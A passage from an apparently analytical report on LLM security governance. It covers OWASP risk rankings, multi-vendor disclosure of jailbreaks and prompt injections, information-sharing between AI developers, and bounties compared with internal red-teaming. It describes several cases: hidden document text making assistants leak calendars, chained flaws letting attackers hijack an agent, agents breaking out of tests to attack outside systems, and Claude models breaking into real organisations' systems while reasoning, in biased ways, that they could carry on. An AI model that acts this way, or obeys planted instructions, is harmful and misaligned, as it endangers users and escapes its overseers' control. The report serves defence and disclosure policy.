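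| Hidden context exposure (system prompt leakage in 2025) | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in how a system stores text for searching) | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | 12 |

Prompt injection came third here, so it is not rare in every public record. It usually appeared with other problems. Of the 18 advisories, ten also involved excessive agency, ten involved improper output handling, and seven involved all three. If OWASP's classifiers gave each incident only its main category, they could have filed many prompt injections under the damage they caused. That would lower the prompt injection count even if companies' defences had no effect.

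Misinformation's ranking also depends heavily on which records are used. The GitHub sample had no cases because security advisories describe flaws in code, and a confident wrong answer usually isn't one. OWASP's data included a database of harms caused by AI, according to ReversingLabs, another security vendor, and that database would contain many wrong answers. Adding more of its records would probably have moved misinformation up the list even if it had not become more common. The GitHub sample is instead biased towards supply-chain risks, because every advisory concerns a published software package, and a flaw in one puts anyone who builds on it at risk.

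OWASP gave the vote more weight because one unusual year of incidents could otherwise overturn the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. That is sensible for a first attempt with patchy data, but it means the list still mainly shows what experts worry about. A company with good records of its own incidents should therefore give those records more weight than the national or global ranking.

### Whether the guidance reduces flaws

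Downloads and membership figures show that people want these lists, but a company can download one without changing its practices. Shifat and colleagues' study shows which flaws occur, but it does not show whether OWASP's list prevents them, because they did not compare projects that followed the list with projects that ignored it.

The researchers found no new kind of coding mistake in LLM software. Developers had advice on preventing the most common flaws, such as letting a stranger's text run as a command, long before LLMs existed. This gives some reason to doubt that such advice works, but advisories record only the failures, so nobody can use them to count the flaws that good advice prevented. The findings also show why a separate list for LLMs is useful. A conventional label identifies the line of code that failed, but not that a planted instruction reached that line through a model.

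The effect of guidance on security would be hard to measure. Companies that adopt it probably have better security teams and would have fewer flaws anyway. They may also look harder for flaws and report more of them, which would make the guidance appear harmful. Researchers could avoid the first problem by choosing at random which companies received help with the guidance, but they would need many companies. If 20% of products had a serious flaw and the guidance cut this to 15%, a trial would need about 900 products in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

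Without such a trial, the main support for OWASP's advice is the reasoning behind it. Models receive instructions and data through the same channel, as Jason Soroko of the security firm Sectigo told ReversingLabs, so each defence makes an attack less likely without ruling it out. Limits on access instead reduce the damage a successful attack can do. If an assistant's credentials can open only one customer's record, an attacker who takes control of the assistant can't use them to steal the whole database, provided that the limit is sound.

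Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with part of this advice. He argues that limiting agents also limits their ability to find and repair their own security gaps, and that companies will respond by adding approval steps. An agent behaves slightly differently every time it runs, so in his view nobody can approve its behaviour in advance. He would prefer systems that detect failures quickly and adapt.

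His point about approval steps is good, since one of the checks in Meged's case approved a harmful command because it looked safe. It is a weaker objection to limiting access, which does not require anyone to predict what the agent will do. Quick detection would also help, but it comes too late when an agent has already sent a customer's medical file to a stranger.

### How quickly the lists age

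Eight of OWASP's ten LLM risks changed rank between 2025 and 2026, and the average move was 1.8 places. Some of this movement reflects the new method, because 2026 was the first year incidents counted towards the ranking. A lower rank does not always mean a risk has shrunk. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth while OWASP widened the category. Advait Patel, a security engineer who leads another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the risks above it had become more urgent.

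The advice has also become dated. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said that when it first appeared, prompt injection seemed comparable to SQL injection, an old attack on databases that careful programmers can mostly prevent. He now considers prompt injection unavoidable. A company that followed the earlier view might have spent its whole budget on filtering prompts and given its agents broad access.

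MITRE updates its catalogue more often. ATLAS had 66 techniques in September 2025, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 84 in the November version. Frequent updates suit analysts who look up individual attacks, but are less convenient for a company that has trained its staff on one version or wants to compare this year's flaws with last year's. OWASP caused the same difficulty when it renamed system prompt leakage, because the new category also covers tool descriptions and other hidden material. Shifat and colleagues published their study, which used the 2025 categories, four months before OWASP replaced them.

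### What vendor membership does to priorities

Many of the people who shape these lists work for companies that sell protection against the risks on them. Wilson is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security firm. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, helped MITRE develop more than a dozen agent techniques for ATLAS. When OWASP moved excessive agency up to third place, Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury praised the decision in OWASP's announcement. Less than two weeks after the list came out, Meiri (2026) used it in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* to present a product from his employer, Akamai.

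This does not prove that vendors distorted the rankings. People who sell agent security see many agent failures, and the vote and the incident data agreed closely on excessive agency. The risk of bias is greater where a group has no incident data to check its members' views against. Vendors also share an interest in making the whole subject look urgent, which a ranking can't reveal because it only compares risks with each other.

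CoSAI's members include several large model developers, and its charter excludes bias, abusive content and malware generation, for which people tend to blame developers. Bounty programmes often exclude the same harms. CoSAI describes these subjects as content safety in its charter and promises to work with other bodies, including the Frontier Model Forum, to avoid duplicating effort. A security group needs limits, and the Forum has since taken up jailbreaks that help attackers. But a company could follow all of CoSAI's guidance and still do nothing about biased answers.

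The groups address such concerns mainly through openness. OWASP invites anyone to contribute, promises to publish its major decisions and now checks its vote against incidents. CoSAI lets people join its technical work without paying and keeps that work separate from its members' products, although members may donate material. MITRE's evidence grades let readers ignore techniques that nobody has used in a real attack.

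An open working group helps outsiders most when they have time to take part. A vendor can pay an employee to attend meetings every week, while a nurse who has seen a hospital chatbot give dangerous advice probably can't attend during her shift. Objecting within 72 hours is also much easier for someone whose job includes reading the project's Slack messages. OWASP could show how much this matters by publishing separate vote results for people who sell security products and people who buy them. If both groups ranked the risks in roughly the same order, there would be much less reason to suspect commercial bias.

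## How findings are passed between companies

A company can learn about prompt injection in general from OWASP's list, but the list does not include the attack that a researcher reported to a competitor last week, which may well work on the company's own products. In Gray Swan's contest on hidden attacks, the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on the other models, but a bounty report about one of these attacks would have gone only to Anthropic.

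Researchers have repeatedly asked Longpre and colleagues where to report a flaw that affects several developers. The answer was often several systems, each with its own form and rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that people who find jailbreaks have no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about them, although the companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it.

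Bounty contracts can make it harder to pass findings between companies. Under the non-disclosure agreement for OpenAI's first three biology bounties, a participant whose prompt also worked on Google's Gemini would apparently have needed OpenAI's permission to warn Google.

### Disclosure when several vendors share a flaw

Suppose a researcher discovers that hidden text in a shared document makes three companies' assistants reveal the user's calendar. Coordinated disclosure would then go roughly as follows:

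1. She confirms the flaw on each product, under each company's rules, because one company's safe harbour does not protect her when she tests another's product.
2. She reports it privately to all three companies, or to a coordinator, which contacts them and looks for other affected vendors.
3. Each company tries to reproduce the flaw and replies that it is affected or not.
4. Everyone agrees on a publication date and keeps the details secret until then.
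5. The companies release their fixes as close together as they can, since one company's fix can show attackers where to look in the other products.
6. The researcher, the coordinator and the companies publish their accounts.

A researcher who contacts the companies herself can publish when she chooses, even if they ask her to wait, unless she has signed an agreement that says otherwise. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. By default, it publishes 45 days after the first report, even if the vendors have no fix, though it can change the date in unusual cases.

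A flaw becomes harder to keep secret as more companies learn of it. If each has an independent 5% chance of leaking it before the agreed disclosure date, the chance of a leak is 14% with three companies and 40% with ten. The slowest company also holds up the rest, so a coordinator needs a deadline that does not depend on everyone being ready.

Companies may never completely fix most jailbreaks and prompt injections. They can instead agree on a partial remedy, such as stopping their assistants from sending calendar data to strangers, and base the disclosure date on when that remedy will be ready. The researcher can then describe the type of attack and its consequences but withhold the exact text that makes it work. Dziemian and colleagues similarly published only attacks that had failed on every closed model.

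Publishing without a fix makes more sense for the calendar flaw than for a jailbreak that produces advice on biological weapons. Users who know about the calendar flaw can disconnect their calendars, but people whom a biological weapon might harm can do nothing useful with the news that a chatbot has a jailbreak. Publishing the jailbreak could still pressure a slow developer, but a researcher could apply much of the same pressure by revealing only that it exists and how long the developer has known.

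### Twelve reporting systems and one form

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including developers, bounty platforms, universities and bodies that coordinate disclosure. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, while nine allow public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organisations in some way. The table shows eight of the systems and the researchers' own form, FLARE-AI.

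| System | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports | Coordinates with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | 4 | 7 | No | Yes |
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| Google (AI programme) | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| CISA (US cybersecurity agency) | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No | Yes |
| AVID (database of AI vulnerabilities) | 6 | 13–19 | No | No |
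| AIAAIC (database of AI incidents) | 9 | 10 | No | No |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Yes | Yes |

Developers probably cooperate less than the last column suggests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all count as coordinating, yet the researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when those competitors could plausibly have the same flaw. The public incident databases AVID and AIAAIC publish entries that anyone can study, but they do not pass reports to the companies that could fix the problem.

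Most forms also have no question about whether the reporter has already published the flaw or is about to, although recipients consider this essential. Only CERT/CC and Google ask. A company that doesn't know may put the report in its ordinary queue while attackers are already reading about the flaw on social media.

FLARE-AI is an open-source form that sends one report to many recipients. The reporter starts by answering yes or no to three questions:

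- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the reporter answers yes to the question about abuse material, the software stops the normal submission and shows guidance on which authorities to contact, since sending the evidence may itself be a crime. The other two answers determine which questions come next, so someone reporting an accidental failure is not asked about attackers. The software then writes the report in a machine-readable format. The reporter can download it without leaving a copy on the server, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, agencies, coordinators and databases.

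For the calendar flaw, the researcher would answer no, yes and no. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made the three assistants, she would select those products, and the software would add the companies to the list of recipients, along with relevant coordinators and databases. She might keep CERT/CC and remove any database that would publish the flaw before the companies had fixed it. The four organisations' own forms have at least 30 required fields in total, compared with six on FLARE-AI.

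Each company would still decide whether the flaw was in scope and worth a reward. FLARE-AI does not negotiate a publication date either, so she would need to do that herself or leave it to CERT/CC.

Longpre and colleagues presented FLARE-AI as a public demo in 2026, and there is no published evidence of routine use. Several organisations had by then committed to connecting their systems to it. Security researchers had tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and these tests exposed confusing terms and missing options. Longpre and colleagues had not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

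Sending reports to many companies at once could also add to the flood of AI-written reports. If five companies each spend an hour on the same worthless report, it wastes five hours instead of one. The researchers acknowledge that people could abuse the system without proper access controls. The system would probably work best if a coordinator checked each report once before passing it to the developers, but someone would have to pay for the coordinator's time.

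### The Frontier Model Forum's private exchange

Developers also exchange findings directly. In March 2025, all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities specific to the most advanced AI. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the members' experts and lawyers had spent the previous year working out what the agreement should cover.

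The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes the terms of an information exchange that began with six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may share jailbreaks and other ways past a model's safeguards, information about people trying to break into or manipulate models, and evidence that a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks. Recipients may use the material only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. For example, a company could use a jailbreak shared by a competitor to test its own model, but not in an advertisement.

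Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange findings confidentially, under legal and technical arrangements that the Forum says protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. Its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum has also used the exchange to develop evaluation data and guidance on prompts in biology and cybersecurity that could serve harmless or harmful purposes.

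The Forum says this sharing has led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but its updates include no figures and no example of a member fixing a flaw because of another member's warning. Without revealing any attack, it could publish the number of jailbreaks shared, the percentage that worked on a second company's model and the median time to a fix. Outsiders need these figures to judge whether the exchange is useful.

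Outside researchers have no direct access to the exchange. A bounty report can reach other developers only if the company that receives it decides to pass it on, and the finder may never learn whether it did. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers and was exploring exchanges with governments.

### MITRE, CERT/CC and the planned federal centre

MITRE's AI Incident Sharing scheme, which began in 2024, collects incident reports from any organisation and circulates anonymised versions among contributors. Reporters must identify themselves to MITRE, and the scheme has no route to public disclosure. Outsiders can learn how particular attacks unfolded from the case studies in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, but not how many reports MITRE receives or how often a report leads to a fix.

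CERT/CC is better suited to a flaw that needs fixing. It accepts reports, including anonymous ones, about any vendor's products and shares the details with affected vendors before publishing a notice. The notices are public, so outsiders can check individual results. But Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers know much less about CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE than software security specialists do.

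To encourage sharing, CISA published a playbook in January 2025 on how its partners can voluntarily share information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and what the agency does with it (CISA, 2025).

In July 2025, President Trump's AI Action Plan proposed an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, or AI-ISAC. An ISAC is a membership body through which companies, usually in one industry, exchange warnings about attacks. The plan assigned the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's cyber office to create the centre, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026 it was still under discussion, and CISA's Nick Andersen knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The government has not publicly announced a launch since, so the centre has no confidentiality rules or results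 to examine. A separate organisation took the name AI-ISAC in October 2025, according to its announcement, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025).

Some potential partners doubt that a new centre is necessary. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's own ISAC, argued for using existing ISACs in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. The Forum's director made a similar case to Congress in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), arguing that building on trusted relationships would be quicker than creating new institutions. Both speak for organisations that would compete with a new centre for members' attention, but the lack of visible progress since 2025 supports their point about speed.

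The US government moved faster on a related problem, the sharing of vulnerabilities identified by AI. In July 2026, it said it would bring AI developers and essential services together to share them, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes the resulting clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, which the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage. Staff check incoming reports, remove duplicates and send the vulnerabilities to vendors through VINCE, a disclosure platform run by Carnegie Mellon.

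Gold Eagle handles flaws that AI finds in software, such as a vulnerability in a hospital's database. It was not set up for flaws in the AI itself, so it has no obvious way to handle a jailbreak that works on three chatbots. Its connection to VINCE could still be useful, because AI developers and infrastructure operators that join will get used to working through an established disclosure system.

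CISA helps run Gold Eagle but has no place on the White House's AI task force. Experts interviewed for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said CISA's absence could make it harder for the task force to work with the operators of essential services.

### Project Glasswing and the Amazon report

Project Glasswing mainly shares access to a model. Anthropic gives selected partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 so that they can find and fix vulnerabilities in important software before attackers do. Anthropic published an initial update on the project in May 2026. In its announcement of Fable 5's return, Anthropic does not explain who may see the vulnerabilities that partners find or how long these must stay secret.

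Amazon belonged to both Glasswing and the Forum when its researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, so it could raise the matter through either group. Yet after the government acted, Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. Anthropic understood that someone had shared a possible jailbreak with the government, and it had reviewed a report it believed was relevant.

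It isn't clear whether Amazon had also told Anthropic privately. If it had, the warning did not give Anthropic enough time or detail to resolve the matter before the government intervened. If it hadn't, the companies had an agreement to exchange jailbreaks but failed to use it in one of the year's most consequential cases.

In response, Anthropic promised the government that it would notify officials of significant jailbreaks, let them test new safeguards, show them its threat reports before publication and take part in the clearinghouse. It also promised to contribute tests and good practice to a common industry standard, but it did not mention other developers in its commitment to report significant jailbreaks quickly. The government could therefore learn of a flaw well before other developers whose models it affects.

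### Does competition law prevent sharing?

Companies that talk to their competitors risk being accused of fixing prices or dividing up the market. In his testimony, Meserole asked for clear guidance on which security information companies may exchange under competition and export-control law. In July 2026, Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bill that would create a narrow exemption for AI developers that share threat information (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*).

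Officials have generally doubted that companies need an exemption from antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited developers to bring him specific concerns. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

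In a 2014 policy statement, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies can usually share technical information about cyber threats without breaking competition law, as long as they avoid subjects such as prices, output and business plans. Technical details of a jailbreak and the measures that block it fit this description fairly well. An agreement to delay new models does not, because it would restrict what customers can buy.

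The companies' own behaviour also suggests that competition law is a manageable problem. They signed the Forum's agreement without an exemption and have exchanged jailbreaks under it. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the cooperation had already been under way for several weeks. Legal advice may still slow the companies down, and a speech by an official does not bind a court. But lawyers should find it much easier to approve the exchange of a jailbreak than a joint decision about when to release a model.

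### Reputation and liability

A company that admits to a flaw may lose customers, face lawsuits or attract regulators' attention. Events in 2026 strongly suggest that these risks discourage openness. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI and other developers disclosed more such breakouts. They often did so weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered the breakouts, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

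Many other incidents remained private. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*, which relays a report by Axios, describes reviews of tens of thousands of cases in which models did something an independent evaluator would consider a problem. Most are not known to have caused harm. Fear of embarrassment could explain the delays, but so could the time it takes to sort through that many cases. Sam Altman said OpenAI's review had gone more slowly than he would like. The number of cases is a less convincing excuse for delay when an outsider has already found the incident.

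Fable 5 was offline for almost three weeks because of a finding that Anthropic considered minor. This gave companies another reason to be cautious about reporting similar jailbreaks to the government. Amazon took less risk because it was reporting a flaw in another company's model, although it also had something to lose as an investor in Anthropic.

The Forum wants to separate voluntary sharing from formally reporting incidents to an authority. It argues that companies will share less if joining an exchange can trigger a legal duty to report. This is reasonable for near misses, which are often useful to other engineers long before anyone knows how serious they are. But the Forum's members would also benefit from a rule that let them discuss embarrassing failures without telling a regulator, so a government that accepts this argument should still require reports of serious incidents.

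In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from certain lawsuits and regulatory action when they share information about cyber threats and defences. But the act keeps coming close to expiring, which makes it hard for companies to plan a permanent exchange around it. Congress extended it to 30 January 2026 (FDD, 2026), and by November it was due to expire in December.

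It is also unclear how many LLM flaws the law covers. An instruction that makes an assistant steal calendar data resembles a conventional cyber threat, but a jailbreak that produces advice on poisons threatens people rather than computers. A lawyer might reasonably doubt that the law protects a company that shares such a jailbreak.

Executives of essential services also lost legal protection for discussing incidents. The government had ended the council that provided this protection, and the 2026 charter for the council's replacement omits it, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. A hospital that finds a flaw in its AI assistant may therefore be more reluctant to discuss it with other hospitals. In November, the AI task force discussed ways for such organisations to report vulnerabilities and attacks without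 fear of legal consequences.

### Who pays and who benefits

Companies may also share too little because the one that does the work gets little of the benefit. In a hypothetical case, one of the Forum's six original members spends $20,000 in staff and legal time preparing a jailbreak for sharing, and the information is worth $10,000 to each of the other five. Sharing gives the other members $50,000 of benefits but leaves the company that shared $20,000 worse off.

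If all six share one jailbreak each, every company spends $20,000 and receives $50,000 worth of information, a net gain of $30,000. A company that receives jailbreaks but shares none gains $50,000. The others can discourage this by sharing less with it, which is practical in a group of six whose members know one another. This would be much harder in a group of several hundred, where nobody would notice one silent member.

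Companies seem to share findings more readily when they benefit directly. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging ways to detect attempts to copy their models by training new ones on the models' answers, according to the blog post *Frontier Model Forum*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Copying threatens their revenue as well as public safety. A jailbreak that helps someone commit fraud mostly harms the victim, so a developer has less to gain by warning its competitors.

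Sharing more findings would not solve the problem if the recipients failed to act on them. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four developers' models under the same conditions to find out how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, but those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300.

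xAI was not among the Forum's six original members, but Google had belonged to the exchange for 16 months. The age of its model may explain part of the result, since Gemini 3.1 was already in use at the beginning of the year. Still, FAR.AI proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that other developers already use, so weak models could be improved without any new discovery. Their developers may have known what to do and been unwilling to accept the cost, which can include extra computing and more refusals of harmless requests.

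Government commitments do not yet cover how companies share findings with each other. Companies that signed the White House's AI accord agreed to hire external auditors, set up internal controls and have board committees review their compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. None of the milestones reported in December 2026 requires a company to warn another developer about a shared flaw, or to fix a flaw it has been warned about.

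## How outside bug finding compares with internal red-teaming

LLM developers rely mostly on their own staff and on outsiders who report through bounties to find flaws. Pogorelec describes OpenAI's security bounty as a complement to its internal Defense Factory, where engineers use the company's models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and to test fixes. The two are complements only if they find different flaws; otherwise, OpenAI is paying twice for the same information.

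### The two side by side

| | Outside bug finding | Internal red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models and internals | Usually none, though some private programmes offer unreleased safeguards | Unreleased models, source code, logs, and models without their safeguards |
| Timing | Mostly after release | Before and after release |
| Variety of skills | Wide, but the company cannot choose who turns up | Narrower, but the company can hire for gaps it knows about |
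| Independence | Researchers draw no salary from the company, but it judges their reports | Testers work for the company whose product they criticise |
| Continuity | People leave when rewards fall or a new programme opens | Staff can run the same tests on every version |
| Cost | Rewards for valid findings, plus staff time to check all reports | Salaries and computing, whether or not anyone finds a flaw |
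| Secrecy | At least one person outside the company knows the method | The company controls who knows |
| Power to get a fix made | Researchers can argue, and can publish if the rules allow | Testers can go straight to the engineers, but managers can overrule them |

Cost is the hardest factor to compare, because it depends on whose hours are counted. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak and calculated that the top reward came to $520 an hour, assuming a skilled person needs about 50 hours. That rate leaves out the hours of people who never succeed, who are most of those who try. In the February 2025 public demo, Anthropic paid $55,000 for about 3,700 hours of attacks, or roughly $15 an hour. Employees at an assumed $100 an hour would have cost $370,000 for the same time.

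However, the four winners put in only about 200 of those hours. Equally skilled employees would have cost $20,000 for that time, less than half of what Anthropic paid. But nobody knew beforehand which four of the 339 participants to hire, and an open contest is partly a way to find them.

Research on ordinary software is also divided on whether bounties cost less than internal security. Piao and colleagues cite earlier work in which they often did. According to the traditional view described by Maillart, Zhao and colleagues in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), bounties cost more for what they deliver but adapt better to new problems. Both views probably predate the surge in AI-written reports, which makes bounties more expensive to run.

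### Blind spots among staff

Longpre and colleagues give four reasons for seeking reports from outsiders: their broader subject knowledge, their new ways of looking for flaws, their independence, and the speed and volume of their work. Longpre and others had already made this case in a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. The first two reasons assume that a company's staff tend to overlook the same things, which is plausible because they learn about a product's risks from the same colleagues.

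The best figures comparing outside and internal bug finding come from web browsers. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, collected 25,358 valid security reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, and 6,066 on Firefox. Outsiders sent 48% of the Chromium reports and 30% of the Firefox ones. The researchers found significant differences between the types of vulnerability that staff and outsiders reported, and concluded that bounties complement the expertise of internal teams.

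Some of the difference probably comes from access rather than blind spots. Far more outsiders reported flaws in the versions of Chromium in public use (1,297) than in the development versions (198), so staff and outsiders were often looking at different software. The vulnerabilities criminals exploited also differed from those outsiders reported. A bounty therefore widens the search but doesn't necessarily direct it towards the flaws attackers will use.

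OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how government testers at CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT agent that OpenAI's own testing had not removed. The testers first thought the vulnerabilities were useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. They then combined the vulnerabilities with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combination worked about half the time, and it let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

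Testers might never have found the two vulnerabilities without knowing conventional security, and might have given up on them without also knowing prompt injection. The case is good evidence for mixing skills but weaker evidence for letting anyone look for bugs, because CAISI's testers were specialists and OpenAI had given them early access to the product.

### What a larger crowd adds

Maillart and colleagues studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. The number of bugs found in a programme rose more than proportionally with the number of researchers who joined it, while each researcher could expect to find only a limited number. They tested the explanation that each researcher's particular skills and habits lead her to some bugs that others miss, but she eventually runs out of bugs she can find.

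In their model, a researcher who has found one bug has a fixed chance, *β*, of going on to find another, and the same chance again after each further bug. The average number she finds is then:

1 ÷ (1 − *β*)

If *β* were, hypothetically, 0.75, each researcher would find four bugs on average. Ten researchers would find up to 40 and a hundred up to 400, though the totals would be lower in practice because some researchers would find the same bugs. To find many more bugs, a company would need more people, because giving the same ten more time would help much less.

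The study cannot show that adding people caused the extra finds. A large product with many bugs also attracts more researchers, because they expect to earn more there.

Outside researchers also lose interest in a programme as it ages. Across the 35 programmes, the rate of finds fell with time *t* since launch, roughly as 1/*t*^0.4. By that formula, a programme produces about 40% as many finds in its tenth week as in its first, and about 20% as many after a year. Later bugs earned higher rewards on average, but this did not make up for the falling chance of finding one. A new public programme also opened about every 57 days and drew researchers away from the older ones. A company can, however, tell its own employees to keep looking after the easy bugs have been found.

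OpenAI's security bounty has not followed this pattern. It had rewarded 209 reports by March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025), and the total reached 409 a year later. The average rose from about nine rewarded reports a month to about 17, probably helped by higher rewards and the steady release of new products and features, which give researchers new targets.

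A large group of outside bug hunters also does less work than its size suggests. The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs* described the turnout for OpenAI's programme in 2023. Even if each of the first 209 rewards had gone to a different participant, fewer than 5% of them would have earned anything.

AI agents may make the number of people looking for bugs matter less. In October 2026, Cathedral, a start-up that works on cyber operations for the US government, broke into Anthropic's business systems and reported it through Anthropic's bug bounty. Its human researchers had tried for a few days without success, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Its agents then got in within 12 hours through flaws in other suppliers' software. They reached some sales, personnel and IT systems, but not Anthropic's source code or its models'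 parameters.

One small firm did work that might once have required many people. Anthropic has very capable agents, yet it had evidently not closed this route. An outsider's choice of where to look can still be valuable even when both sides have similar tools.

### Playing down bad news

The third premise is that outsiders will report flaws that employees might describe too gently. An employee who calls a new model unsafe may delay a launch that her colleagues have worked on for months and that her manager may benefit from. Without lying, she may choose the milder of two reasonable explanations for what she finds.

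In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. The models had repeatedly written that they believed they were in a simulation, and the company largely accepted this.

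In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. Its researchers reran the most serious case from several points with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change what Claude Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers attributed the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

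The first explanation was more favourable to Anthropic's models, as the premise would predict. But Anthropic's own staff corrected it, and the company attributed the error to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. The episode shows that insiders can misjudge their own product, but it doesn't show that they did so to protect the company.

Outsiders have their own interests. Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the bounty's rules by not disclosing the full extent of its activity, and said its own monitoring had flagged some of that activity before Cathedral reported it. A security firm that hopes to win customers may also be tempted to exaggerate a problem that an employee would play down.

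Outsiders' independence is also much less useful if a non-disclosure agreement stops them from publishing, which weakens the case for private bounties more than for public ones.

### What staff can do that outsiders cannot

The opposing argument starts from access. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* points out that defenders can give AI agents their source code and can use the newest models before attackers have anything comparable. Outside researchers usually lack both advantages as well. The company is building the Defense Factory around a repeated cycle:

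1. Agents make an inventory of the company's systems and link each one to its code and the team responsible for it.
2. They scan the code and look for ways to attack the systems, and add the results to existing vulnerability reports.
3. They try to reproduce each suspected vulnerability in an isolated copy of the software.
4. They assign confirmed vulnerabilities to the right team.
5. They prepare and test a patch, people review it, and someone checks again after its release.

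A bounty hunter can do some of the second and third steps, usually without the source code, but cannot see which team owns a server or whether a patch has reached every copy of it. In its follow-up checks, OpenAI found patches that engineers had merged into the code but that were not yet running everywhere.

The cycle grew out of a security sprint, a short period when staff put aside other work to find and fix flaws. More than 250 people took part, covering over 100 service areas, and they closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Partners With Cathedral to Boost AI-Powered Cyber Defences* reports that the company assigned a quarter of its product engineers to an earlier sprint, which appears to be this one.

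Staff had begun by collecting existing findings into a shared list, so they probably knew about some of the 53 issues before the sprint. If so, the first day is better evidence that staff can get issues fixed than that they are good at finding them. A company can take a quarter of its product engineers off their normal work, which no outsider can do, but this is expensive. If 250 people each spent one 40-hour week on the sprint at an assumed $100 an hour, the labour cost $1 million, as much as ten of OpenAI's largest base rewards.

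OpenAI also published figures on the quality of the results:

| Measure | OpenAI's figure |
|---|---|
| Findings that duplicated another | 37% |
| Findings that agents reproduced in running software | 19.5% |
| False positives remaining after that check | 0.81% |
| Fixes that engineers later had to undo | 0.53% |

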